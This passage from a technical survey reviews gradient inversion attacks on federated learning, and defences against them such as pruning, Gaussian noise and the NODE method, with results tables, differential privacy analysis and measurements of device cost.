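The two studies also disagree about how much pruning is enough. Zhou and Zhu report that their attack recovered nothing important once p exceeded 0.6, while Huang and colleagues could still recognise images at 0.9. Zhou and Zhu's attacker worked from an estimate of the gradient, based on how the deletion changed the model. Their threshold of 0.6 reflects the limits of that attack and would be unsafe as a general recommendation.

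### Newer attacks on the same defences

Ren and Zhang tested each defence against five attacks. They used ResNet-18 networks with sigmoid activations, which are easier to attack than the usual kind, and batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows SSIM for three of the attacks and the mean over all five:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack by Zhu and colleagues (2019) | Diffusion-model attack (2025) | CI-Net (2023) | Mean of five attacks |
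|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.21% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Pruning, p = 0.9 | 89.66% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 87.09% | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Noise, σ = 0.004 | 85.06% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Pruning appears to protect the images almost perfectly against the 2019 attack, but CI-Net, which rebuilds them with a generative network, recovered them nearly as well as if there had been no defence. The mean SSIM of 0.22 is misleadingly low because it averages CI-Net's score with those of four attacks that mostly fail. An attacker would use CI-Net, so the highest SSIM in each row is the better guide. By that measure, the stronger noise protected the images much better than pruning, but it reduced accuracy by 4.6 points more.

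The result for pruning also depends on the images. CI-Net's SSIM against pruning was 0.85 on CIFAR-10, 0.36 on chest X-rays and 0.11 on ImageNet, though on ImageNet it reached only 0.65 with no defence. Larger images are harder to rebuild, so a low score on them may be weak evidence that pruning protects a client with small images.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

A non-adaptive attack treats a defended update like an ordinary one, while an adaptive attack uses what the attacker knows about the defence. The difference matters most for pruning, because the server can tell from the zeros in an update which entries the client removed.

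*SVDefense* measured the effect on MNIST digits. With pruning at p = 0.9, a standard attack reached a PSNR of 12.9 and an LPIPS of 0.50, which suggests good protection. When the attack accounted for the pruning, PSNR rose to 36.1 and LPIPS fell to 0.02, a nearly perfect copy. The other four defences in the test, including Soteria, also looked much weaker against adaptive attacks.

Noise is harder for an attacker to overcome than pruning. When a defence depends on a few hidden random values, an attacker can estimate them along with the image. But Gaussian noise uses a separate random value for every parameter, and *SVDefense* argues that averaging over simulated noise does not help the attacker. In its tests on CIFAR-10, the SSIM between reconstructed and original images was 0.84 with no defence, 0.69 with pruning and 0.25 with Gaussian noise.

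*SVDefense* also found that clients whose images came mostly from a few classes were easier to attack. An average over clients can therefore hide poor protection for a clinic that sees mainly one disease.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, built an attack that needs no special design for each defence. They trained a neural network to turn defended updates back into images, using other images that resembled the client's. These are its mean squared errors on single CIFAR-10 images, with a small network as the shared model:

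| Defence | Attack from 2020 | Attack with a learned image model (2021) | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Pruning, p = 0.99 | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |

For comparison with the table, a flat image in CIFAR-10's average colour has an error of about 0.06 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The 2020 attack's error was more than twice that against both defences, so its result shows mainly that the attack failed. Wu and colleagues' network had a lower error than the flat image, so the defended updates still contained information about the pictures. It worked nearly as well with 5,000 training images as with 50,000. But the tests used batches of at most four images, and the attack may be much weaker on larger batches.

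Yue and colleagues tested more realistic updates, from batches of 16 photographs after five passes of local training. At a pruning ratio of 0.95, the reconstructions still looked similar to the originals. The researchers also built a variant of the attack that generates a realistic new picture with the same content, such as the same kind of object in a similar scene. The new picture's pixels need not match the original's, so SSIM and PSNR can be low even when the picture reveals what the photograph showed.

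### Recovering sentences from language models

Text seemed safer than images for some time, because an attacker has to recover whole words in the right order and cannot adjust them gradually like pixels. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, showed that this was too optimistic. They attacked BERT while it learned to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. For model quality they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guesses no better than chance. It was 0.77 with no defence. The table shows how pruning affected it, along with ROUGE-1 for updates computed from a single sentence:

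| Pruning ratio p | Model quality | ROUGE-1, attack ignores the pruning | ROUGE-1, attack allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.8% | 89.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.9% | 89.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.9% | 87.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.7% | 85.9% |

With no defence, the attack had a ROUGE-1 of 87.7%. Pruning 99% of the entries therefore reduced the model's quality by over 40% but barely affected an attacker who adapted to the pruning. Testing only the non-adaptive attack would have suggested almost complete protection at every pruning ratio. Word order was harder to recover, with a ROUGE-2 of 64.3% with no defence and 60.2% at p = 0.99.

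Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on the same task with their trained network, which placed 62% of words correctly with no defence, 59% with pruning at p = 0.99 and 54% with a small amount of noise. Larger batches protected the data more than pruning did. In Feng and colleagues' tests without a defence, ROUGE-1 fell from 88% for a batch of one sentence to 55% for a batch of 32.

Feng and colleagues also tested clipping with noise and reported ε at δ = 10⁻⁵:

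| Noise level | Model quality | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 11 billion |
| 0.005 | 0.60 | 440 million |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 110 million |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.4 million |

Their attack still recovered a substantial part of the text at almost every noise level, and they concluded that noise cannot stop it. The experiment supports that conclusion only for the weak noise they tested. An ε in the millions gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the runs never tested differential privacy at a strength that would be expected to work.

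BERT is so large that the noise ruined the model long before it gave a useful privacy guarantee. With its word embeddings frozen, BERT has about 86 million trainable parameters. At a noise level of 0.001, the noise added to a sum of clipped gradients is about nine times the maximum length of any one clipped gradient, and at 0.05 it is more than 450 times that length. Larger batches or cohorts would reduce this damage, as they did in Google's keyboard models.

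### Why σ alone does not give ε

Ren and Zhang list their noise only as σ = 0.001 and σ = 0.004, and Zhou and Zhu report only standard deviations between 0.001 and 0.009. Neither paper's accuracy figures can be matched to a privacy budget ε, because computing ε also requires the clipping norm C, the number of rounds, how the server or client samples the data, and δ.

The protection from a given amount of noise depends heavily on the clipping norm C. With σ = 0.004 and C = 1, a single noisy sum has μ = C/σ = 250, which gives essentially no protection. With C = 0.004, the same σ gives μ = 1. Zhou and Zhu describe no clipping, and without a limit on the length of gradients, no amount of noise gives a finite ε. Their noise reduced accuracy from 84.10% to 80.64% at a standard deviation of 0.001 and to 65.32% at 0.009, so a defence can lower accuracy by almost 19 points and still provide no differential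 privacy guarantee.

Noise can be much longer than a gradient and still fail to hide it. Suppose a gradient has a million entries and the noise is ten times as long as the gradient. The noise's length is about √1,000,000 = 1,000 times its standard deviation in each entry, so that standard deviation is only a hundredth of the gradient's length. Someone testing whether a particular gradient is present can combine the evidence from all million entries, which gives a signal 100 times the noise's standard deviation (μ = 100).

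This helps explain a puzzling result from Yue and colleagues. They added noise ten times as long as the clipped gradient, which severely lowered accuracy, yet the attack still revealed the outlines of the photographs. They report ε values from 1.0 to 108 for their five noise levels, but the printed list pairs the heaviest noise with the largest ε, so it must be in reverse order. If an ε of 1 covered each update, the attack could not recover recognisable outlines of arbitrary photographs. The reported ε of 1 probably relies on reductions in ε, such as those from random selection, that do not apply against a server that receives the update itself.

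### Noise at right angles to the gradient

Ren and Zhang's own defence, called NODE, aims to keep the useful part of the gradient intact. For a gradient g, the client draws random noise, removes the part that points along g, and scales the rest to a fixed multiple of g's length. It sends

g′ = g + n, where n is at right angles to g and ‖n‖ = ‖g‖ tan θ

The designer chooses α = cos θ in advance, and the cosine similarity between g′ and g is then always α. At α = 0.1, the noise is 9.95 times as long as the gradient.

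On CIFAR-10, NODE did better than the other defences. At α = 0.1, its accuracy was 89.31%, close to pruning's 89.66%, and CI-Net's SSIM was 0.08 instead of 0.85. On chest X-rays, NODE had 89.26% accuracy and an SSIM of 0.06, compared with 86.11% and 0.36 for pruning. Accuracy stays high partly because the noise shrinks with the gradient, so there is no noise floor.

Ren and Zhang also claim that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of tan θ/b. Here b is a number such that no example's gradient is more than b times as long as the average gradient. The claim is false, because NODE reveals the length of the gradient exactly. The gradient and the noise form the two short sides of a right triangle, so

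‖g′‖ = ‖g‖/α

and anyone who knows α can multiply the length of g′ by it to get the length of g.

This breaks the definition of differential privacy. Let α = 0.1, and suppose that the gradient has length 1 with a certain record in the data and 1.01 without it. NODE's output then has length exactly 10 in one case and 10.1 in the other. Let O be the set of all outputs of length 10. Its probability is 1 with the record and 0 without it, so the definition requires

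1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

No finite ε satisfies this for any δ below 1, and pruning fails for the same reason.

Scaling every gradient to the same length first would not repair the guarantee. NODE's output would still lie at exactly the angle θ from a gradient g with probability 1 if g is the true gradient and probability 0 if it is not.

The proof also wrongly sets the total length of NODE's noise equal to the noise that DP-SGD adds to each parameter. For a model with d parameters, DP-SGD's total noise is about √d times as long. Even without the other problem, the matching noise multiplier would be tan θ/(b√d). For a ResNet-18 with 11.1 million parameters at α = 0.1, that is at most 0.003, whereas the theorem gives up to 9.95.

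Finally, the number b may not exist when clients have different data, because individual gradients can stay long while their average shrinks to zero.

The low SSIM scores are real evidence, but of the same kind as the early pruning results. Ren and Zhang do not describe an attack that uses the known angle, so it is unclear how well NODE would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

### How far a real ε limits reconstruction

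Ren and Zhang also prove a lower limit on the attacker's error, for DP-SGD as well as for their own method. They divide the length of the noise by the fastest rate at which the gradient can change with the image, and conclude that any image whose gradient equals the noisy one must be at least that far from the original. But a small colour image has 3,072 pixel values and a ResNet-18 has 11.1 million parameters, so a noisy gradient almost never equals the gradient of any image. An attacker instead looks for the image whose gradient is closest to the noisy one. In a linear approximation, the only noise that affects this search is the part that a change in the image could also have produced, which is about √(3,072/11,100,000), or 1.7%, of the noise's length. The proven limit therefore greatly overstates the protection that the noise provides.

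Differential privacy gives a limit that holds for every attack. Suppose that an attacker who saw the output of training without a person's record would reconstruct that record correctly with probability κ. This covers everything the attacker already knows or can guess. The definition of differential privacy then caps the probability of success with the record included at

e^ε · κ + δ

At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000. Even so, if κ is one in a trillion, as when guessing a random 12-digit number, the first term is only about 0.000002%, and δ adds a little more.

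For Gaussian noise with total privacy loss μ, there is a sharper limit,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The table gives this limit for three levels of privacy, with ε at δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Chance of success without the record | μ = 1 (ε ≈ 4.4) | μ = 3.2 (ε ≈ 18) | μ = 10 (ε ≈ 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
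| 1 in 100 | 9% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.009% | 5.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a billion | 0.005% | 99.8% |

(The 84% for a yes-or-no fact is higher than the 69% given earlier for detecting whether a client took part. Changing a client's data can move the clipped sum by up to 2C, twice as far as removing the client.)

The guarantee at ε = 18 is too loose for most purposes, but it still almost completely protects a secret that an attacker would otherwise have a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing. At ε ≈ 92 the guarantee is useless even for such secrets, and at the values in the millions that Feng and colleagues report, it is useless for anything an attacker would want to know. Pruning and NODE provide no such guarantee at any setting.

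The limit protects only the unit the guarantee covers, and only against observers who see the data after noise is added. With central noise, a curious server could therefore run the attacks described above as if there were no noise.

The value of κ depends on what counts as success. A guess is very unlikely to match an unknown photograph pixel for pixel, so κ is tiny and even a loose ε can rule out an exact copy. An attacker who knows that the photograph shows one of ten patients starts with a 10% chance of naming the right one, and at ε ≈ 18 the upper limit on that chance is 97%.

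## What the defences cost the client device

Clipping a finished update adds almost no work for a device, but clipping each training example's gradient separately can multiply memory use and training time. Pruning needs little computation and shrinks the upload. Both defences also change how many rounds training needs, and noise changes how many clients each round uses. These changes can add more to a device's workload than the defence itself.

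### Clipping once per round

For client-level privacy, the client trains as usual and clips only its finished update. Clipping takes about two multiplications per parameter, one to compute the update's length and one to scale the update. For a ResNet-18 with 11.1 million parameters, that is about 22 million multiplications, compared with roughly half a billion for a forward pass on one CIFAR-10 image. The client also has to keep a copy of the model it received, so that it can subtract it from the trained model to get the update. At 4 bytes per parameter, this copy takes up 44 MB.

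*DART* (2025) measured training time and energy on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board with a modest GPU and 8 GB of memory. Training a ResNet-18 on 64 small images took 0.39 seconds and 1.43 joules with ordinary federated averaging, and 0.41 seconds and 1.53 joules with FedProx. At every step, FedProx subtracts the received model from the current one and adds a multiple of the difference to the gradient, which takes about as much arithmetic as clipping an update. Clipping should therefore take roughly 0.02 seconds on this board. A client that trains for five passes over 500 images processes about 40 batches in 16 seconds, so clipping its update once would lengthen its training by about 0.1%.

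The client draws one random number for every parameter, but only once per round, if the noise is local or distributed; the server draws them if the noise is central.

### A gradient for every example

Sample-level privacy takes far more computation because DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient at every local step. Ordinary training is fast partly because it adds these gradients together as it works backwards through the network, without producing each one separately.

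The simplest implementation of DP-SGD stores every example's gradient until it has clipped them all. For the same ResNet-18, a batch of 64 needs 64 × 44 MB = 2.8 GB. The Raspberry Pi 3 in *End-to-End Evaluation of Federated Learning and Split Learning for Internet of Things* (2020) had 926 MB in total, enough for about 20 of these gradients if it stored nothing else. In *Privacy is What We Care About* (2019), a Raspberry Pi 3 crashed even during ordinary training with batches of eight, though a Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 GB handled batches of more than 40. Storing the gradients of a speech model with 250 million parameters would take 1 GB for each example in the batch.

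Per-example clipping also takes time. *Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification* (2026) timed federated training between two homes on one thread of a server processor. A round with DP-SGD took about 3.4 times as long as a round with mild feature suppression, a defence that leaves the training steps unchanged. Each timed round also included combining the updates and testing the model, so the slowdown in training alone was probably larger.

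Hospitals are the clients best suited to sample-level privacy, and they can often handle the extra time and memory that per-example gradients require because they can train on a server with a large GPU. Phones usually need client-level privacy, which does not require per-example gradients.

### Finding the lengths without storing the gradients

The client needs the length of each example's gradient but does not need to keep the gradient itself. Two-pass methods therefore compute the lengths in a first backward pass. The client then multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/‖gⱼ‖), treating that factor as a constant, and runs a second backward pass on the sum of the scaled losses. Scaling a loss scales its gradient by the same factor, so the second pass produces the sum of the clipped gradients.

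If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, adding a second backward pass lengthens a training step by about two thirds. According to *FlashDP* (2025), storing the gradients uses more memory and disrupts the GPU's usual optimizations, while methods that avoid storing them repeat much of the gradient computation. *FlashDP* combines the work into a single pass.

Ghost clipping finds the length of each training example's gradient from numbers that training already computes. For a single example, the gradient of a fully connected layer is the table of products between the layer's inputs and the slopes of the loss at its outputs. If the inputs are (3, 4) and the slopes are (1, 2, 2), the gradient has six entries, 3, 6, 6, 4, 8 and 8, and its length is 15. This equals the length of the inputs, 5, times the length of the slopes, 3. The client can therefore multiply the two lengths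 without building the table. It then adds up the squared lengths over all layers and takes the square root to get the length of the whole gradient.

The gradient's length (its norm) is harder to compute for text, because the same layer processes every token (a word or piece of a word) and the example's gradient is the sum of one such table per token. The norm of that sum also depends on how the tables overlap. Ghost clipping accounts for the overlap by comparing every token with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of tokens in the text.

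Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, replace the exact length with an estimate. The client multiplies the output slopes by a random matrix with only 32 columns before combining them with the inputs. The resulting table is much smaller than the gradient, but its squared length is the same on average. The formulas in their paper give the following extra memory per example for a layer of 8,192 × 2,048 parameters, at 4 bytes per number:

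| Method | Text of 512 tokens | Text of 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Building the gradient one layer at a time | 67 MB | 67 MB |
| Ghost clipping | 2 MB | 134 MB |
| Randomised clipping | 0.07 MB | 0.5 MB |

Randomised clipping needs about 1 MB for the random matrix, which the whole batch can share. Ghost clipping already adds little overhead for the short messages people type on phones, so randomised clipping is useful mainly for long documents.

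Ullah and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on texts of 4,096 tokens. Peak memory for the largest layer fell by 39%. This saving is much smaller than the table suggests because the layer's inputs and output gradients, which ordinary training also needs, take up memory too. Estimating the length took 98% less arithmetic than computing it exactly, and the total computation for that layer roughly halved. The time measurements come from an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, so they do not show how long the method would take on a phone.

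The estimate is sometimes too low, which leaves the clipped gradient longer than C. Allowing for this in the privacy calculation requires slightly more noise. At ε = 0.7, the noise multiplier rose from 4.07 to 4.35. At ε = 2 and 9, Ullah and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between randomised and exact clipping.

### Microbatches, clipping-free networks and special hardware

A client can also save memory by splitting the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches. If each microbatch holds one example, the client computes a gradient, clips it, adds it to a running total and discards it. This needs about 89 MB for the ResNet-18 instead of 2.8 GB, but training is slower because the GPU can no longer process the batch in parallel.

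Larger pieces are faster, and a client can save more time by clipping only the average gradient of each piece, but this weakens the signal. Changing one example can reverse a clipped average of length C, which moves the sum by 2C, so the sum needs twice the noise. *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula et al., 2026) applies the same rule when a client clips a whole batch at once. Each piece also contributes at most C, however many examples it holds. If a batch of 64 is split into eight pieces of eight and all the gradients are equal, the signal-to-noise ratio is 16 times lower than with per-example clipping. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, the averages are shorter and C can be smaller, but the ratio is still about six times lower.

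*DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) avoids clipping by limiting how much each layer of the network can stretch its input. These limits let the client calculate the size of the largest gradient that any example could produce. The calculation multiplies a few numbers per layer and takes the same time for any batch size. The client can then compute the batch's average gradient in the ordinary way and add noise scaled to the largest possible gradient. After every step, it has to adjust the parameters to keep the layers within their limits.

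The limits on how far each layer can stretch its input have to be set carefully. If each of 50 layers can stretch its input by up to 10%, the bound on the gradient, and the noise with it, can grow by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117. If each layer shrinks its input by 10%, almost no signal gets through and the network barely learns. Béthune and colleagues therefore favour layers that preserve length. The noise still has to cover the worst case, even if real gradients are much shorter. An ordinary pre-trained network also does not meet the restrictions.

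DataGuard, by Sanjaya and colleagues, adds circuits to a training chip for a client that does not trust the training app to protect its data. The chip labels each 512-byte block of memory to show whether it has received noise. A special instruction adds the noise and measures the length of the data, and another checks that length against C. Only data that passes these checks can leave the device.

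In simulations, DataGuard slowed training by 0.09% to 0.20% on average when the client clipped each batch as a whole, and by 0.31% to 0.55% with per-example clipping. Sanjaya and colleagues compared it with chips that were already running private training, so these figures cover only the enforcement and leave out the much larger slowdown from clipping. Enforcing the same rules in software could be far slower, because wiping the chip's memory between examples would take about 0.3 seconds for a batch of eight, ten times as long as the training step. The simulated chips included Google's TPU, a data-centre processor, and the design does not work for GPUs.

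### The time to draw noise

Ren and Zhang timed one pass through CIFAR-10 with each defence, on hardware they do not name. Training a ResNet-18 took 84.2 seconds without a defence and 108.3 or 115.2 seconds with noise, depending on the noise level. This overhead of 29% to 37% is small for DP-SGD, probably because they did not clip each example's gradient separately. Their definition of DP-SGD simply adds noise to the gradient.

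If one pass covered all 50,000 images in batches of 16, the client drew noise 3,125 times, and each draw of 11.1 million random numbers took about 8 to 10 milliseconds. The time per draw does not depend on the batch size, so batches of 64 would cut the total time spent drawing noise to about a quarter.

### Selecting the largest entries

To prune an update to its k largest entries, the client finds the kth largest magnitude and deletes every smaller entry. Sorting all 11.1 million magnitudes would take roughly 260 million comparisons. Selection algorithms need only a few comparisons per entry because they do not sort the rest. A fixed threshold, as in the experiments by Sahu and colleagues, requires only one comparison per entry.

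Huang and colleagues tested pruning in 2021 on a desktop GPU (RTX 2080 Ti) and a data-centre GPU (V100), and found that it lengthened training by about 4%. Federated clients that prune only their finished updates would do so once per round instead of at every training step.

Ren and Zhang's times were less consistent. A pass took 99.2 seconds with pruning at p = 0.9 and 83.7 seconds at p = 0.99, slightly less than without a defence. Random variation between runs is a likelier explanation than theirs, which is that backpropagation is faster with pruned gradients. Pruning starts only after backpropagation has finished, and their two noise levels should also have taken the same time but differed by 7 seconds.

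Error feedback, which saves the pruned entries for later rounds, needs as much storage as the model. That is 44 MB for the ResNet-18 and 1 GB for the speech model, and the phone has to keep this data until the server next selects that phone. Clip21-SGD2M, which applies error feedback to clipping, stores both a gradient estimate and a running average on each client, for a total of 88 MB with the ResNet-18.

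### How much upload pruning saves

A pruned update contains the remaining values and their positions. At p = 0.99, the ResNet-18 update has 111,000 entries left. With 4 bytes for each value and 4 for its position, the client sends about 0.9 MB instead of 44 MB. At the upload speed of 1 MB/s that McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones, the upload would take about one second instead of 44.

When many entries remain, the client can save space by sending one bit per parameter to show whether it kept that entry:

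| Pruning ratio p | Values with a list of positions | Values with one bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 MB (no positions needed) | – |
| 0.5 | 44 MB | 24 MB |
| 0.9 | 8.9 MB | 5.8 MB |
| 0.99 | 0.9 MB | 1.8 MB |
| 0.999 | 0.09 MB | 1.4 MB |

Pruning does not shrink the download. A phone that has missed some rounds needs the whole current model, so at p = 0.99 a round still transfers about 45 MB, compared with 89 MB without pruning. The server could send only the latest changes to clients that took part in the previous round, but the combined changes would cover many more parameters than any one client's update, because different clients keep different entries. If 100 clients each kept a random 1%, their average would have nonzero values for about 63% of the parameters.

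The saving also shrinks if pruning makes training take more rounds. At p = 0.9, each round transfers about 50 MB, so total traffic falls only if the number of rounds rises by less than a factor of 1.8. If only upload traffic matters, the limit is a factor of 7.6, but the device has to repeat its local training in every extra round.

### Why noise cancels the saving

If a client adds noise before uploading, it has to generate a random number for every parameter, including those that pruning set to zero. The update then has no zeros left, so the client has to send all 11.1 million values, and the noise makes them hard to compress. Adding noise only to the entries that the client kept would not protect the data, because the positions of those entries depend on the data.

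A client could add noise before pruning without weakening the privacy guarantee. But local noise is usually much larger than the signal in each entry, so the client would mostly keep the entries with the largest noise.

Secure aggregation has a similar effect because its random masks cover every entry a client might send. Kairouz and colleagues use whole-number noise, which reduces the size of each entry instead. At 16 bits per value, the ResNet-18 update takes up 22 MB rather than 44 MB.

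With central noise, clients can still send pruned updates, since the server adds the noise after they arrive. Clients that prune with a shared mask can add the noise themselves, to the selected entries only. They also don't need to send the positions of those entries, so the upload is 0.44 MB at p = 0.99.

### Defences that search for a good disguise

Some defences do far more computation on the device. Soteria measures how strongly each input to the network's last layer depends on the original image, then uses the results to mask part of that layer's gradient. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 inputs, so measuring them one by one takes 512 backward passes. In Ren and Zhang's test, a pass through CIFAR-10 with Soteria took 9,349 seconds, 111 times as long as without a defence. With the same slowdown, the 16 seconds of local training on the Jetson board would become about 29 minutes.

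*CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2025) reports an overhead of only 0.31% for Soteria and 0.002% for its own defence, also called CENSOR. These percentages cannot be relative to the time of one training step, because CENSOR generates 20 random replacement gradients, tests each on the client's data and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. That takes at least 20 extra forward passes, about as much work as six or seven ordinary training steps. The percentages may be relative to a much longer process, so they are of little use for judging the overhead on a device. Ren and Zhang's figure is more consistent with the algorithm.

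### Few measurements on small devices

Measurements of privacy defences on phones and small boards are scarce. *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026) gives one of the few energy figures, for federated averaging with differential privacy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3. Training took 135 rounds, each using 43 joules and transferring 48 MB. In total, it used 5,800 joules, about a tenth of a typical phone battery's charge, and transferred 6.5 GB.

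The figures come from a review that combined results from many devices, from Jetson boards to microcontrollers such as the ESP32. The ESP32 has only about half a megabyte of built-in memory, so it could not run a model that needs 48 MB of communication per round. The 43-joule figure therefore cannot apply to every device in the review, and comparing it with a figure for undefended training on different hardware would not show how much energy the defences add.

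Energy use does not always rise in proportion to training time either. *DART* includes FedPrime, a method for making models more robust that took 8.28 seconds per batch on the Jetson board, 21 times as long as federated averaging. It used 8.2 joules, less than six times as much energy, because the board drew less power while running it. In *Flower* (2020), training a model to recognise human activities on the processor of a Jetson Nano instead of a Raspberry Pi could take 10 minutes longer but use almost 60% less energy.

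Energy figures from large GPUs are even less useful for estimating a phone's battery use. In *PrivacyBench* (2026), training an image network without defences on brain scans took 585 seconds and used 0.026 kWh, an average power draw of about 160 watts. The Jetson board drew about 3.7 watts during ordinary training.

*Flower* also found that local training took longer than any other operation, including communication, on the devices it timed. Where that holds, a threefold slowdown from DP-SGD would slow nearly the whole round, while pruning would save little time. With a larger model and a slow connection, the upload can take longer than training. On the Jetson board, the example client trains for 16 seconds but would need 44 seconds to upload its update at 1 MB/s.

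### The cost of the whole training run

Client-level privacy adds little work for a device in each round but can add a lot over a whole run, because it often needs much larger cohorts to reduce the noise. If each of T rounds selects m of N clients, a client takes part in T·m/N rounds on average. In the next-word experiment with 763,430 users, the run without privacy selected each user 0.54 times on average, so many never took part. The private run selected each user about 33 times. Each additional round requires another download, local training session and upload on the phone.

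The speech benchmark by Pelikan and colleagues shows how this works for a large model. The table assumes 4 bytes per parameter, or 1 GB for each download and upload. All four rows use the same model, 2,006 rounds and at most ten local steps per round, so they differ only in the numbers of clients:

| Clients N | Cohort m | Client participations in total | Rounds per client | Traffic per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
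| 34,753 (actual run) | 1,024 | 2.1 million | 59 | 118 GB |
| 1.7 million | 51,200 | 103 million | 60 | 121 GB |
| 7.0 million | 204,800 | 411 million | 59 | 117 GB |
| 69.5 million | 204,800 | 411 million | 5.9 | 12 GB |

The larger cohorts needed for a meaningful privacy guarantee would multiply total computation and traffic by 50 to 200. The load on each phone stays about the same if the population grows as fast as the cohort, and in the last row it falls to a tenth. Recruiting millions of willing clients therefore spreads the work, but the phones together still use far more energy. Even 12 GB is a lot for a phone, and at 1 MB/s each upload of this model would take about 17 minutes.

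Pelikan and colleagues also chose plain SGD for local training because LAMB, the optimiser they used on the server, could need too much memory on small devices. LAMB stores two running averages for every parameter, which would take up another 2 GB.

A phone transfers much less data when it trains a keyboard model. The largest of Google's 2023 models is about 26 MB, so a phone that took part in eight rounds would transfer about 410 MB in total.

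Google's newer system trains on encrypted uploads in trusted hardware, which removes most of this load from the phone. The phone no longer needs to hold the model in memory for training, compute gradients or stay available for later rounds.
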